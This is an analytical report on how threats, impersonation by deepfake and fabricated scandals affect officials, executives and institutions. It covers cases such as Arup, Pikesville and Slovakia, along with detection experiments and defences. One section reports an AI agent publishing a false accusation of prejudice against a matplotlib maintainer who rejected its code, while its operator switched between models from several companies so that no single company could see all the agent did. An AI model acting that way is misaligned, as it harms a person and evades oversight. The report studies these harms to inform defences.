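Ward and colleagues could not show that harassment caused the 80 departures, or that 222 was an unusual number. Health officials were also exhausted, and some lost their jobs in disputes with elected politicians. *The Exodus of State and Local Public Health Employees* (Leider, Castrucci and colleagues, 2023) found that nearly half the staff of state and local health agencies left between 2017 and 2021, and that the departures had begun before the pandemic. Many leaders who had suffered abuse stayed.

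The clearest damage was to the departments' powers. Weber and Barry-Jester (2021), in *Over Half of States Have Rolled Back Public Health Powers in Pandemic*, counted at least 26 states that had passed laws permanently weakening public health authority. These laws lasted longer than any vacancy. But the abuse and the laws mostly came from the same anger. Legislators were responding to voters and businesses that disliked the restrictions, and they would probably have passed many of these laws even if nobody had threatened a health officer.

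One case connects threats to a reversed decision. Nichole Quick, the health officer of Orange County, California, ordered residents to wear masks in public in May 2020. Opponents threatened her, and she resigned on June 8. The Los Angeles Times reported that her acting replacement turned the order into a recommendation within days. The health officer had sole authority, and the county soon filled the post with somebody who used that authority differently. Several county supervisors had also opposed the order, so the threats were not the only pressure on Quick or her replacement. California limited the effect by requiring masks statewide the following week, so a higher authority that can overrule a local decision is another kind of backup.

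### Decisions changed by fear

An attacker may gain more from a frightened official who stays than from one who resigns, because the official keeps the legal authority of the post and the attacker doesn't have to risk an unknown successor. Fear can also spread well beyond the person threatened, because colleagues hear about the threat.

Threats against US legislators and judges are common. The US Capitol Police investigated 14,938 concerning statements and actions directed at members of Congress, their families and staff in 2025, up from 9,474 the year before. The US Marshals Service counted 564 threats against federal judges in the year to September 2025. These totals measure law enforcement's workload, but not whether anyone voted or ruled differently because of the threats.

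A few politicians have said that fear affected decisions. In December 2020, President Trump's allies in Pennsylvania were asking Congress to reject the state's electoral votes. Kim Ward, the Republican leader in the state Senate, told The New York Times that if she refused to sign their letter, "I'd get my house bombed tonight." Her statement is unusually good evidence because it is first-hand and was made at the time of the decision. But she was describing what would happen if she refused, and she may have been exaggerating. She also had ordinary political reasons to support a president whom her voters liked.

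Peter Meijer, a Republican congressman from Michigan, told the magazine Reason in January 2021 that some colleagues had voted against certifying the presidential election because they feared for their families. Mitt Romney, then a senator, similarly told his biographer McKay Coppins, for *Romney* (2023), that another senator had leaned towards convicting Trump in his second impeachment trial until colleagues told the senator to think of his children.

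These accounts are second-hand, and the legislators in them are anonymous. They may also have cited fear because it is a more sympathetic excuse than ambition for a vote their friends disliked. The known cases didn't decide either outcome. The House rejected the objections to certification by wide margins, and the Senate fell ten votes short of convicting Trump, so fear changed the verdict only if it swayed at least ten senators.

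In February 2024 the Speaker of the British House of Commons, Lindsay Hoyle, broke with convention to allow a vote on a Labour amendment about a ceasefire in Gaza. He said he had wanted to give members a wider choice because he was worried about threats to their safety. Opponents thought he had instead yielded to pressure from Labour's leaders, who were facing a rebellion. He apologized for the decision. If his explanation was honest, threats against ordinary members changed how the Commons conducted its business without any of them leaving Parliament.

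Judges rarely say that a threat changed a ruling. Such an admission would invite an appeal and could end the judge's career, so their silence is not evidence either way. Legislators can be more candid in anonymous surveys. In a survey the Brennan Center published in 2024, 43% of state legislators said they had received threats in the previous three years, and about half believed that abuse had deterred colleagues from taking on controversial topics. People often see fear in colleagues more readily than in themselves, but the legislators may also have been guessing.

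Researchers have given the most detailed account of changes to their own work. In 2003, members of Congress and a conservative group publicly questioned a list of federally funded studies, many of them about sex or drug use. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, surveyed the 162 scientists in charge of those studies, and 82 responded. About half said they now removed potentially controversial words from grant applications, and about a quarter said they had dropped whole topics. Most had kept their jobs, so staffing data would have shown almost none of these changes. However, the pressure came mainly from the risk of losing funding, and scientists upset by the controversy may have been more likely to reply.

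A study of behaviour would be more convincing than this testimony. *Organized Crime, Violence, and Politics* (Alesina, Piccolo and Pinotti, 2019) examined decades of parliamentary speeches by politicians from Sicily and found that they spoke about the mafia less after more violent election campaigns. Violence may also have changed who ran and who won, so the decline may not be due to individual politicians becoming afraid to speak. The finding still suggests that intimidation can change what a legislature discusses even when every seat stays filled, though the mafia had a record of killing people that few online harassers could match.

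Researchers could try something similar with courts that assign cases at random. If judges who had received threats began to rule differently from colleagues with similar cases, the difference would probably not be due to chance. But this comparison would show no effect if a threat to one judge frightened the whole court equally.

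## Impersonation of officials and executives: case reports

An impostor uses a key individual's authority without removing that person, so the weak point is the institution's procedure for accepting a voice or message as an order. Training deputies to stand in for a finance director gives no protection against this, and may give an impostor more people to imitate.

### Impostors who contacted politicians

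In September 2024, the office of Ben Cardin, who then chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, received an email that seemed to come from Dmytro Kuleba, who had just stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin had met Kuleba before. SecurityWeek's *Sophistication of AI-Backed Operation Targeting Senator Points to Future of Deepfake Schemes* quotes a Senate security notice saying that on a video call that followed, the caller looked and sounded as Kuleba had in the past. But he pressed Cardin for an opinion on firing long-range missiles into Russia ("I need to know your answer") and asked loaded questions about the coming US election. Cardin and his staff ended the call and contacted the State Department, which confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba.

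The caller probably wanted Cardin to say something rash about a candidate. That could have embarrassed the senator, but the committee would still have met. The fake looked and sounded like Kuleba, but it failed because he would not have talked like that.

In May 2025, senators, governors and business leaders heard from someone posing as Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff. According to SecurityWeek's *US Government Is Investigating Messages Impersonating Trump's Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles*, the impostor seemed to have the contacts from her personal phone, and some people heard a voice like hers that may have been AI-generated. Salon (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the impostor asked in one message for a list of people Trump could pardon, and that some recipients believed the messages were real. They grew doubtful when the impostor asked for a cash transfer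 and made grammatical errors. It is unclear whether anyone sent a list or money.

A month later someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* reports that the impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. The State Department thought the aim was to get information or access to accounts. One official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were "not very sophisticated" (Lee, 2025, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*), but the department still warned all its embassies.

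The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traces the impersonations back to 2023 and says the targets included officials' relatives and acquaintances. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025), once the impostors had someone's attention, they chatted about current events, asked about US policy, proposed meetings with senior officials, and requested personal documents or money. This behavior looks like espionage and fraud. No government office is known to have carried out a false order in any of these cases.

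Public cases probably over-represent failed attempts. An impostor who got a foreign minister to share a confidential opinion would have good reason to keep quiet, and the minister might never find out. Such a leak could damage a negotiation without stopping the ministry from working.

### Companies that paid

Companies have lost much more, because some of their employees can send large sums on instruction. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email from someone posing as the firm's chief financial officer in London. It invited him to a video meeting about confidential transactions. He was suspicious at first, but the meeting reassured him, and he sent about HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers. Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm*, reports that the employee discovered the fraud when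 he checked with head office, about a week after the first contact.

*LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written reply to a legislator in June 2024, reports that police believed the fraudsters had recorded the deepfake meeting in advance. On this account the meeting involved no interaction, although people often describe it as a conversation. Police also believed that the fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by text. If the meeting was prerecorded, an unexpected question might have exposed the fraud.

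Arup told Prakash that the fraud did not affect its financial stability or its operations. That is plausible, since the firm has some 18,000 employees and the loss was about 1% of its annual revenue of around £2 billion. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *'This happens more frequently than people realize'* (2025) and pointed out that nobody had broken into the firm's systems.

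The Arup case was also unusual. Hong Kong police recorded only three fraud cases involving deepfakes between the start of 2023 and May 2024, and Arup's accounted for about 98% of the money involved.

A case that US prosecutors made public in November 2026 suggests that this kind of fraud has since become an organized business. The Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announces charges against three men arrested in Spain and Britain that summer. (The department uses "super intelligence" for what news reports call AI.) All three were awaiting extradition, and no court has tested the allegations.

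According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), the indictment covers July 2024 to February 2026. The men allegedly posed as a company's chief executive, asked an employee for help with a confidential deal, and referred the employee to outside lawyers, whom they also impersonated. One of the "lawyers" then told the employee where to wire money. Companies lost more than $129 million in total. The victims include hospital systems in Missouri and California, a bank in Rhode Island and a pet food company in Florida.

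The six losses that prosecutors itemized total $31.9 million, or about $5.3 million each. At that average, $129 million would mean about 24 victims. CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* reports that the men targeted thousands of companies, so perhaps 1% of them paid. The true share could be higher if the other losses were smaller. A 1% success rate is very profitable for a fraudster, but it would be poor for someone trying to disrupt a particular hospital.

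| Impersonated person | Who was contacted | Request | How the fraud came to light | Known cost | Core function lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dmytro Kuleba, 2024 | Senator Cardin | Opinions on missiles and the election | Odd questions, then a check with the State Department | None | No |
| Arup's finance chief, 2024 | An employee in Hong Kong | 15 transfers | The employee checked with head office | $25.6 million | No |
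| Susie Wiles, 2025 | Senators, governors, executives | A pardon list, cash | Odd requests and bad grammar | Unknown | None reported |
| Marco Rubio, 2025 | Three foreign ministers, a governor, a member of Congress | Contact on Signal, probably to gain information or access | Not public | None known | No |
| Chief executives and lawyers, 2024–26 | Employees of thousands of companies | Large wire transfers | Not public | Over $129 million (alleged) | None reported |

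### Losses that an institution can't absorb

In January 2016, fraudsters who did not use AI posed by email as the chief executive of FACC, an Austrian maker of aircraft parts, and got an employee to send them about €50 million. FACC recovered around €10 million. Four months after the fraud, the supervisory board dismissed the real chief executive, Walter Stephan. The impersonation therefore led to the removal of a key individual, but the company kept making aircraft parts and the fraudsters had no say in who replaced him.

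In 2023, Heartland Tri-State Bank, a small bank in Kansas, sent out about $47 million in a few weeks on the orders of its real chief executive, Shan Hanes, who had fallen for a cryptocurrency fraud. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that employees bypassed the bank's transfer limits because the requests came from Hanes. Regulators closed the bank that July.

The employees were willing to bend the rules for the real Hanes, and an impostor relies on the same willingness. A convincing copy of his voice might have achieved much the same. The case also shows how much a wider system can absorb, because another bank took over the deposits and the branches reopened on the next working day. A charity or a small town that lost a comparable share of its money would have no protection like deposit insurance.

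### How well people recognize a fake

Experiments give little reason to rely on employees to spot deepfakes. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 529 people listened to real and artificial speech and spotted the fakes 73% of the time. Hearing examples of fakes beforehand helped only slightly. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested newer technology that copied particular speakers. Listeners took the clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, and recognized a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time.

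People also struggle to tell real faces from artificial ones. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) asked 315 people to sort photographs of real faces from artificial ones. They were right 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Another 219 people, who had some training and got feedback after each answer, were right 59% of the time. In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers with about 86,000 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5%, which they couldn't distinguish from guessing. The average was 62% for audio and 57% for video.

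These participants knew that some of what they heard or saw was fake. Employees usually don't, so detection rates at work could be lower. But the participants mostly judged strangers, while Cardin had met Kuleba and could judge what he was likely to say. The generators have improved since these experiments, so the results are more likely to overstate how well people can detect fakes today.

Even a listener who is good at spotting fake voices would not help much in an ordinary office, because nearly all calls are genuine. Suppose one call in 1,000 is fake, and a listener catches 73% of fakes but also wrongly suspects 27% of genuine callers. In 1,000 calls, the listener would suspect about 270 genuine callers and catch at most one impostor, which is too many false alarms to keep up with for long.

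### False orders in a war

A more serious version of the claim is that an impersonator could issue a false order in a crisis. On March 16, 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers put a fake video on a Ukrainian television channel's website in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The Ukrainian government had warned the public two weeks earlier to expect something like this, and Zelensky quickly posted his own video dismissing the fake. No unit is known to have surrendered because of it.

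The video was crude, with a head that didn't fit the body, but even a flawless one might still have failed. Soldiers get their orders from their commanders, so a unit that saw the video would have had good reason to check with an officer or by radio.

In June 2023, hacked radio and television stations in Russian regions near Ukraine broadcast a fake speech by Vladimir Putin announcing martial law and a general mobilization. The Kremlin denied it the same day, and a real mobilization would have required a signed decree. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a deepfake showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft. It drew about 700,000 views and several Indian news outlets picked it up, but it contained no instructions.

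Older hoaxes without AI came closer to doing serious harm. On November 28, 2008, while gunmen were still attacking Mumbai, a caller claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert for about a day, the newspaper Dawn reported the following week. Mukherjee denied making the call, but Pakistan's government insisted it came from a number at the Indian foreign ministry.

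If the call was a hoax, as most accounts since have held, one person on the telephone led a nuclear-armed state to move its forces. The order to the air force was genuine and came from Zardari himself, so no system for authenticating orders would have caught the hoax. Armed forces generally protect their chain of command well. A US president ordering a nuclear strike, for example, has to give a code, and a familiar voice is not enough. But the information that leaders act on often reaches them through an ordinary call.

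Hawaii had a similar failure in January 2018. A supervisor at the state's emergency agency ran an unannounced drill in which he posed as US Pacific Command and played a recorded warning of a missile attack. The recording included the word "exercise" but also the sentence "This is not a drill." An employee who believed it sent a real alert to phones across the state, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. Governor David Ige learned within about two minutes that the alert was false, but didn't say so on Twitter for another quarter of an hour, partly because he had forgotten his password. The agency, which had allowed one person to send an alert, has since required two.

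### False statements that move markets

Markets can react to a false report before anyone can deny it. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. US share prices fell by about 1% within minutes, briefly erasing some $136 billion in value, and recovered almost as fast once the agency and the White House denied the story.

On January 9, 2024, someone took over the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and posted that the agency had approved a new kind of bitcoin fund, with a made-up quotation from its chairman, Gary Gensler. The price of bitcoin rose by more than $1,000. Gensler denied the news about 15 minutes later, and the price fell by more than $2,000. The SEC had switched off two-factor authentication on the account six months earlier.

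Anyone who bought at the top lost money, and the later denials did not recover it. Still, trading continued in both cases, and the SEC's decision-making was unaffected; it did approve the funds the next day. A false statement seems able to move a price until the real person responds. It would be more dangerous if the fall itself caused lasting damage, for example if someone impersonating a central banker started a run on a weak bank whose depositors could withdraw by phone within the hour.

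### Call-back rules and second signatures

In most of these cases, contacting the real person or institution immediately exposed the impersonation. Cardin's staff asked the State Department, and Arup's employee asked head office. In July 2024, an executive at the carmaker Ferrari received a call in the voice of its chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. Bloomberg reported that the caller hung up when the executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier.

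A call-back rule requires an employee who receives a large or unusual request to ring the sender on a number already on file. Unlike the common advice to ask a caller to turn their head, the rule doesn't depend on the quality of the fake. Arup made its 15 transfers over about a week. If they were of equal size, a phone call after the first would have saved nearly $24 million.

An employee who calls back to verify a request needs a number that did not come from the caller. In the $129 million scheme, employees who spoke to the lawyers may have felt that they were checking the story, but the person whose story they were checking had chosen the lawyers. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) reports that one defendant allegedly kept a script worded to discourage employees from talking to colleagues. An employee who believes the matter must stay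 secret will also see a reason to skip the call-back.

If an impostor convinces 10% of the employees he reaches, and half of those skip the required call-back because "the boss" demanded discretion, 5% of attempts succeed. If the bank instead won't release the money until a second employee has separately confirmed the order, and that employee wrongly approves one false order in 20, only 0.5% succeed. The second rule is much stronger because the person who has been fooled can't waive it the way Heartland's employees waived theirs.

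There is little direct evidence on how much rules requiring a second approval reduce losses. Reports of averted frauds come from firms that chose to publicize them, so they miss cases where a rule worked without attracting attention. A proper test would compare losses at similar firms with and without such a rule, or send harmless fake requests to both groups.

There is better evidence on recovering stolen money. The FBI's *Internet Crime Report* for 2024 describes some 3,000 cases in which the bureau asked banks to stop fraudulent payments, and it froze 66% of the money. In March 2025, a finance director in Singapore sent $499,000 after a video call with fake executives. When they asked for another $1.4 million, the director became suspicious and told the bank and the police, who recovered the full $499,000 within days. Recovery depends on someone noticing the fraud quickly, and money that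 has passed through several countries or into cryptocurrency is much harder to get back.

Some decisions leave no time for a call to verify the order. A power-grid operator told to cut supply because of a fire may have a minute to comply and may be unable to reach the person who supposedly gave the order. An institution can prepare by agreeing on codes in advance or by deciding which actions staff must never take on one person's word. Either safeguard could also block a real order, for example from someone who has lost the code, so a grid operator has to judge whether that is more likely than an impostor.

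## Discrediting: experiments and cases

Someone who wants to discredit a key individual usually needs the distrust to last until a board, a minister or the voters remove that person from their post, whereas an impostor needs people to trust the person for only a few minutes. Researchers have run many experiments on how fabricated scandals change opinions of the person shown, but they know much less about whether that person loses their job.

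### Whether a fake scandal does damage

*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) tested whether deepfakes deceive people more than older kinds of falsehood. In autumn 2020, the researchers showed 5,724 Americans a news feed about candidates for the Democratic presidential nomination. Some feeds included an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written story or a sketch by an impersonator. Others included an ordinary attack ad or nothing extra.

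According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%. In an early version of the paper, reported by Nieman Lab, people who saw the video rated Warren about 4.5 points lower on a 100-point scale than people who saw no scandal. The text, the audio and the attack ad each lowered her rating by about as much.

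*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) tested fake sex, corruption and prejudice scandals on 2,085 people and found that the videos substantially damaged reputations, while text-only fakes did not. Both this finding and Barari and colleagues' may be right, because theirs is based on one famous senator, about whom many participants had probably already made up their minds.

A less polished deepfake can do more harm than a more polished one. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study of 443 participants by Gillian Murphy and colleagues, for which an undergraduate with no special training made fakes of two Irish politicians. The most polished version of one story, made with a paid service, reduced people's desire to vote for Simon Harris by 23%, while a plain audio version reduced it by 31%. The fakes of Mary Lou McDonald had no effect on voting intentions.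 The paid version did have a greater effect on memory than text, with 25% of participants falsely remembering the invented event, compared with about 6% of those who read about it.

Barari and colleagues also found that people doubt sensational claims. In a second task, 89% of participants spotted a fake of Donald Trump announcing his resignation, but only 21% spotted one of Hillary Clinton making a mild point about a tax plan. An attacker therefore faces a trade-off, because people are also more likely to doubt a claim shocking enough to end a career. The trade-off is probably weaker for a little-known official, since strangers don't know what would be out of character.

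### Warnings and corrections

Telling people that a video is fake helps but doesn't fully restore the victim's reputation. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed participants a deepfake of a fictional local official admitting to a bribe. Participants then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

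In the second of their three experiments, people who saw the fake without a warning gave an average of 2.14. People who had first read that the video was a deepfake gave 0.62. A control group, for whom background noise hid the confession, gave −0.29. The warning therefore removed about 60% of the effect:

(2.14 − 0.62) / (2.14 + 0.29) ≈ 0.63

Even participants who said they believed the warning rated Carter as guiltier than the control group did. In the first experiment, people who had read the warning also judged him about one standard deviation less suitable for public office than the control group did, which is a large effect in psychology.

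The effect on a real official would probably be smaller. Carter is fictional, so the video was nearly all that participants knew about him, whereas a real planning officer's colleagues have years of other evidence. Some participants may also have answered as they would about a character in a film.

In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with a fake witness who accuses a politician of a hit-and-run. They ran two experiments with 1,250 people each. Giving people a warning and also telling them that the supposed witness had fraud convictions still only halved the effect. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people hold on to a discredited accusation when nothing else explains the event. If so, naming the real driver would clear the politician better than any label on the video. They also note that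 corrections often do repair general impressions of a person, as opposed to beliefs about a specific incident.

Time may do more to repair a reputation damaged by a deepfake than viewers' disbelief or fact-checks. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports on a study by Michael Hameleers and colleagues that followed over 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands for about a week in 2021. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathizing with the Capitol rioters, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate politician, attacking immigrants. Most viewers found the videos hard to believe but still thought less of the politicians, especially if they had supported them before. Fact-checks made the videos even less believable but did not repair the reputations. The damage had largely faded by the end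 of the week.

This seems to conflict with Dan's paper, whose title describes the harm as "reducible through journalistic fact checks". One possible reason is that Hameleers's fakes were so far out of character that few people believed them, so there was little false belief for a fact-check to correct.

### The liar's dividend

Once people know that recordings can be faked, a guilty person can dismiss a real one as fake. Researchers call the benefit of doing so the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five experiments with 15,287 Americans. Participants read about or watched a real scandal over offensive remarks by one of four former politicians. Then they saw either no response or an invented statement from the politician calling the story false. One version of the statement stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other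 blamed political opponents.

After written reports, these denials raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. A gain of 0.2 would move a typical politician from the 50th percentile of support to about the 58th. In the first experiment, the share of people opposing the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Supporters of the other party also became slightly less opposed.

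The denials failed in three of four tests against video. The exception was in November 2022, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Growing awareness of deepfakes since the first experiment in early 2021 could explain the change, as could the election that had just taken place. Video generators have improved greatly since then, so denials may work better against video now.

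Deepfakes may not have added much to politicians' ability to deny damaging stories. Claiming that a story was fake worked better than apologizing, but Schiff and colleagues found no clear difference between that claim and a plain "I didn't say that", which politicians have always been able to use. In one experiment, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim also eliminated its benefit, which was already small.

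A neutral-looking label that calls a genuine video a deepfake may protect a guilty person better than their own denial does. When Clark and Lewandowsky put a deepfake warning on a genuine video of Carter's confession, the average guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.29. A similar test in their third experiment found a smaller drop that could have been due to chance.

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes a case outside the laboratory, in which a Sudanese public figure named Ardol responded to a damaging recording by posting that it is now easy to imitate anyone's voice. Many people who replied weren't persuaded, and some told him he wasn't important enough to fake. Technical signs of fakery were only one of several reasons people gave for distrusting such posts. They also often cited the source's reputation or their own politics.

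The liar's dividend can reduce the danger of blackmail to an institution, because genuine documents lose some of their force if the victim can plausibly call them forgeries. But it also means a board can learn little from an official's denial, since a guilty official can now deny genuine evidence as convincingly as an innocent one can deny a fake.

### What the experiments leave out

In nearly all of these experiments, people see one or two falsehoods and answer questions within minutes. A real campaign could last for months and reach the same people through friends, newspapers and anonymous accounts. Hameleers and colleagues showed some people their video twice within a week. The repetition increased the damage in the United States without making the video more believable. It is hard to predict from this what two hundred viewings in a year would do. They might gradually damage a reputation,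 or people might lose interest.

The larger limitation is that the participants had no power over the person shown. A school board or a company's directors decide whether someone keeps a post, and a few of them can settle the matter. An average shift of 4.5 points among the public is very weak evidence about whether those few will change their minds.

Board members also have reasons to act that survey participants don't. A member who thinks a recording is probably fake may still vote for a suspension because parents are protesting outside, or because keeping the director would look terrible if the recording were real. But board members usually know the director and can ask for an investigation. Experiments on the public can't show which of these influences is stronger.

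### The Pikesville recording

The clearest case of someone losing a post because of a fake is that of Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland. On January 17, 2024, a recording began to circulate in which he seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Segelbaum and Griffin (2025) report in *‘Life will never be the same’* that one of the Instagram accounts that carried it had 261,000 followers. Education Week (2024) describes a school community divided over whether the recording was real.

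The school administrators' union suggested early on that someone had made the clip with AI. The school system investigated, and GZERO Media's *Alleged AI crime rocks Maryland high school* reports that Eiswert had to leave the school temporarily. Police did not announce that the clip was fake until April 25, 99 days after it appeared, when they charged the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien. They believed he was retaliating for an inquiry into his handling of school money.

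Darien later accepted a plea deal and a four-month jail sentence for disrupting school operations. According to Newsday, he acknowledged the evidence against him without directly admitting guilt. Eiswert didn't return to Pikesville and later led a middle school in the same district.

Eiswert was severely harmed and lost his post, although he stayed in the profession. The school kept teaching under other leadership while it dealt with angry callers and extra security. That disruption counts as slower work on the four-level scale used for the election office. It isn't clear whether the quality of the voice mattered much. A written transcript from an anonymous "witness" might also have led to an investigation, though it would probably have reached fewer people.

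### Two elections

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 30, 2023, a fake audio clip appeared that seemed to capture Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová discussing how to buy votes. According to the International Press Institute's *Fake voices of Europe*, Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister with pro-Kremlin views, posted it on Telegram that day. Šimečka and Tódová quickly denied it, but the country was entering the quiet period before the vote, when the law restricts campaigning and election coverage.

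The clip was crude. In The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election*, Tódová said it had seemed too silly for anyone to believe. Still, a fact-checker at the news agency AFP estimated that it reached more than 100,000 people on Facebook and another 30,000 on Instagram. Others received it in chain emails. Šimečka's party finished second to Robert Fico's, and Fico became prime minister. Šimečka remained leader of his party.

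Researchers still disagree about whether the clip changed the result. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the clip played a key role in mobilizing disenchanted voters, but describes its own analysis as speculative. *Beyond the deepfake hype* rejects the idea that a deepfake swung the election and puts more weight on conditions in Slovakia, including politicians who spread misinformation themselves.

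The vote count suggests that the clip did not decide the election. Fico's party won by about 148,000 votes, so roughly 74,000 people would have had to switch from Šimečka to Fico to produce that margin. That is more than half of the people known to have seen the clip on Facebook and Instagram, and many of them would never have voted for Šimečka.

Polling error explains at least part of the surprise that the result was less close than earlier polls had shown. Exit polls questioned people who had already voted, after the clip had spread, and still wrongly put Šimečka's party ahead. The clip may have had a smaller effect, which could have mattered in forming a coalition.

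Ireland's case had similar timing but a different result. Shortly before the presidential election of October 24, 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. The Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* reports that a fake correspondent then declared the election cancelled and said her rival, Heather Humphreys, would automatically become president. The bulletin was more an attempt to mislead voters about whether they still had a choice to make than an attack on Connolly's character.

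The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reports that the video stayed up for almost 12 hours and was shared nearly 200 times. Meta took down the account two days before the vote. The Irish Times attributes the removal to a query from the Irish Independent, while the Irish Examiner credits the Electoral Commission. The media regulator also contacted Meta, according to The National's *AI deepfake video disrupts Irish presidential race* (2025).

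Connolly won with about 63% of the vote, a lead of more than 30 points. The fake may have put off a few of her supporters, but it could hardly have changed the result, so the election is a poor test of what the same video might do in a close race. Removing the video didn't give complete protection. Art O'Leary, head of the Electoral Commission, later told a parliamentary committee that dealing with such videos was like "whack-a-mole", as RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'* reports.

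### An AI agent attacks a maintainer

An AI agent published a post falsely accusing matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh of prejudice for rejecting its code. It used no forged recording. The post is dated February 11, 2026, and by February 12 Willison was linking to a reply on Shambaugh's own blog. Shambaugh therefore answered the accusation within about a day, but the original post stayed online.

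Shambaugh kept his role. Actuarial Review's mid-2026 profile, *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution*, still describes him as a volunteer maintainer and says the rejection followed a policy that requires human contributors. His fellow maintainers could read the original exchange instead of relying on the agent's account. Matplotlib also has several maintainers, unlike XZ Utils, so it could have continued without him.

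The coverage added another falsehood. Shambaugh complained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that an Ars Technica report attributed sentences to him that he had never written. He guessed that a chatbot had made them up because it couldn't read his site, which blocks AI tools. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

It is uncertain how much the agent acted on its own. In a later post that Longterm Wiki reproduces, Shambaugh wrote that the operator had come forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why.

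### Timing, suspension and quality

| Case | How convincing the fake was | How long it stood | The decision that mattered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pikesville | Enough to divide the school | 99 days until police called it fake | The school system removed the principal while it investigated | He didn't return to the school |
| Slovakia | Crude | Denied quickly, but still spreading at the vote | An election two days later | His party lost; he stayed its leader |
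| Ireland | Realistic, with poor lip movements | Almost 12 hours on the original account | An election two days after the removal | She won easily |
| Matplotlib | A written accusation only | About a day without a reply | No vote or review was pending | He kept his role |

Across these cases, the quality of a fake predicts its effect poorly. The Slovak clip became famous even though it was crude, while the more realistic Irish one had very little effect. This is consistent with the experiments, in which text and plain audio sometimes did as much harm as video.

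Timing should matter because the harm fades. As an illustration, suppose a fake lowers a candidate's rating by 4.5 points, as in the Warren experiment, and the harm halves every two days, which roughly matches the recovery that Hameleers and colleagues saw. The harm left on voting day is then

4.5 × 0.5^(days before the vote / 2)

This gives 3.2 points for a fake released the day before the election and 0.4 for one released a week before. Few improvements in quality could make an eightfold difference. But the Irish result suggests that even a well-timed fake can change the outcome only if the race is close.

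For someone who can be suspended, the speed of the investigation matters more than the calendar. Suspending first is often sensible. If the Pikesville recording had been genuine, leaving the principal in charge would have harmed his students. The cost comes from how long the suspension lasts. Suppose an office receives four false accusations a year, each against a different person, and suspends each of them for 99 days. On average, it is then missing about one person all year:

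4 × 99/365 ≈ 1.1

If an institution can clear accused people in three days, it loses at most about 12 working days a year in total, and the quality of the fakes hardly matters. But even a short suspension would disrupt an office with only one qualified person, and several accusations in the same week could still leave a committee without a quorum.

These conclusions rest on four cases that became news, only one of which involved an employer's decision. The most successful smears may never become news, because a committee that passes over a candidate because of a false recording may not tell anyone, and the candidate can't deny an accusation they haven't heard. Researchers could learn more by giving real school governors or company directors a realistic accusation and asking whether they would suspend the person, while varying the quality of the recording and the time allowed to check it.
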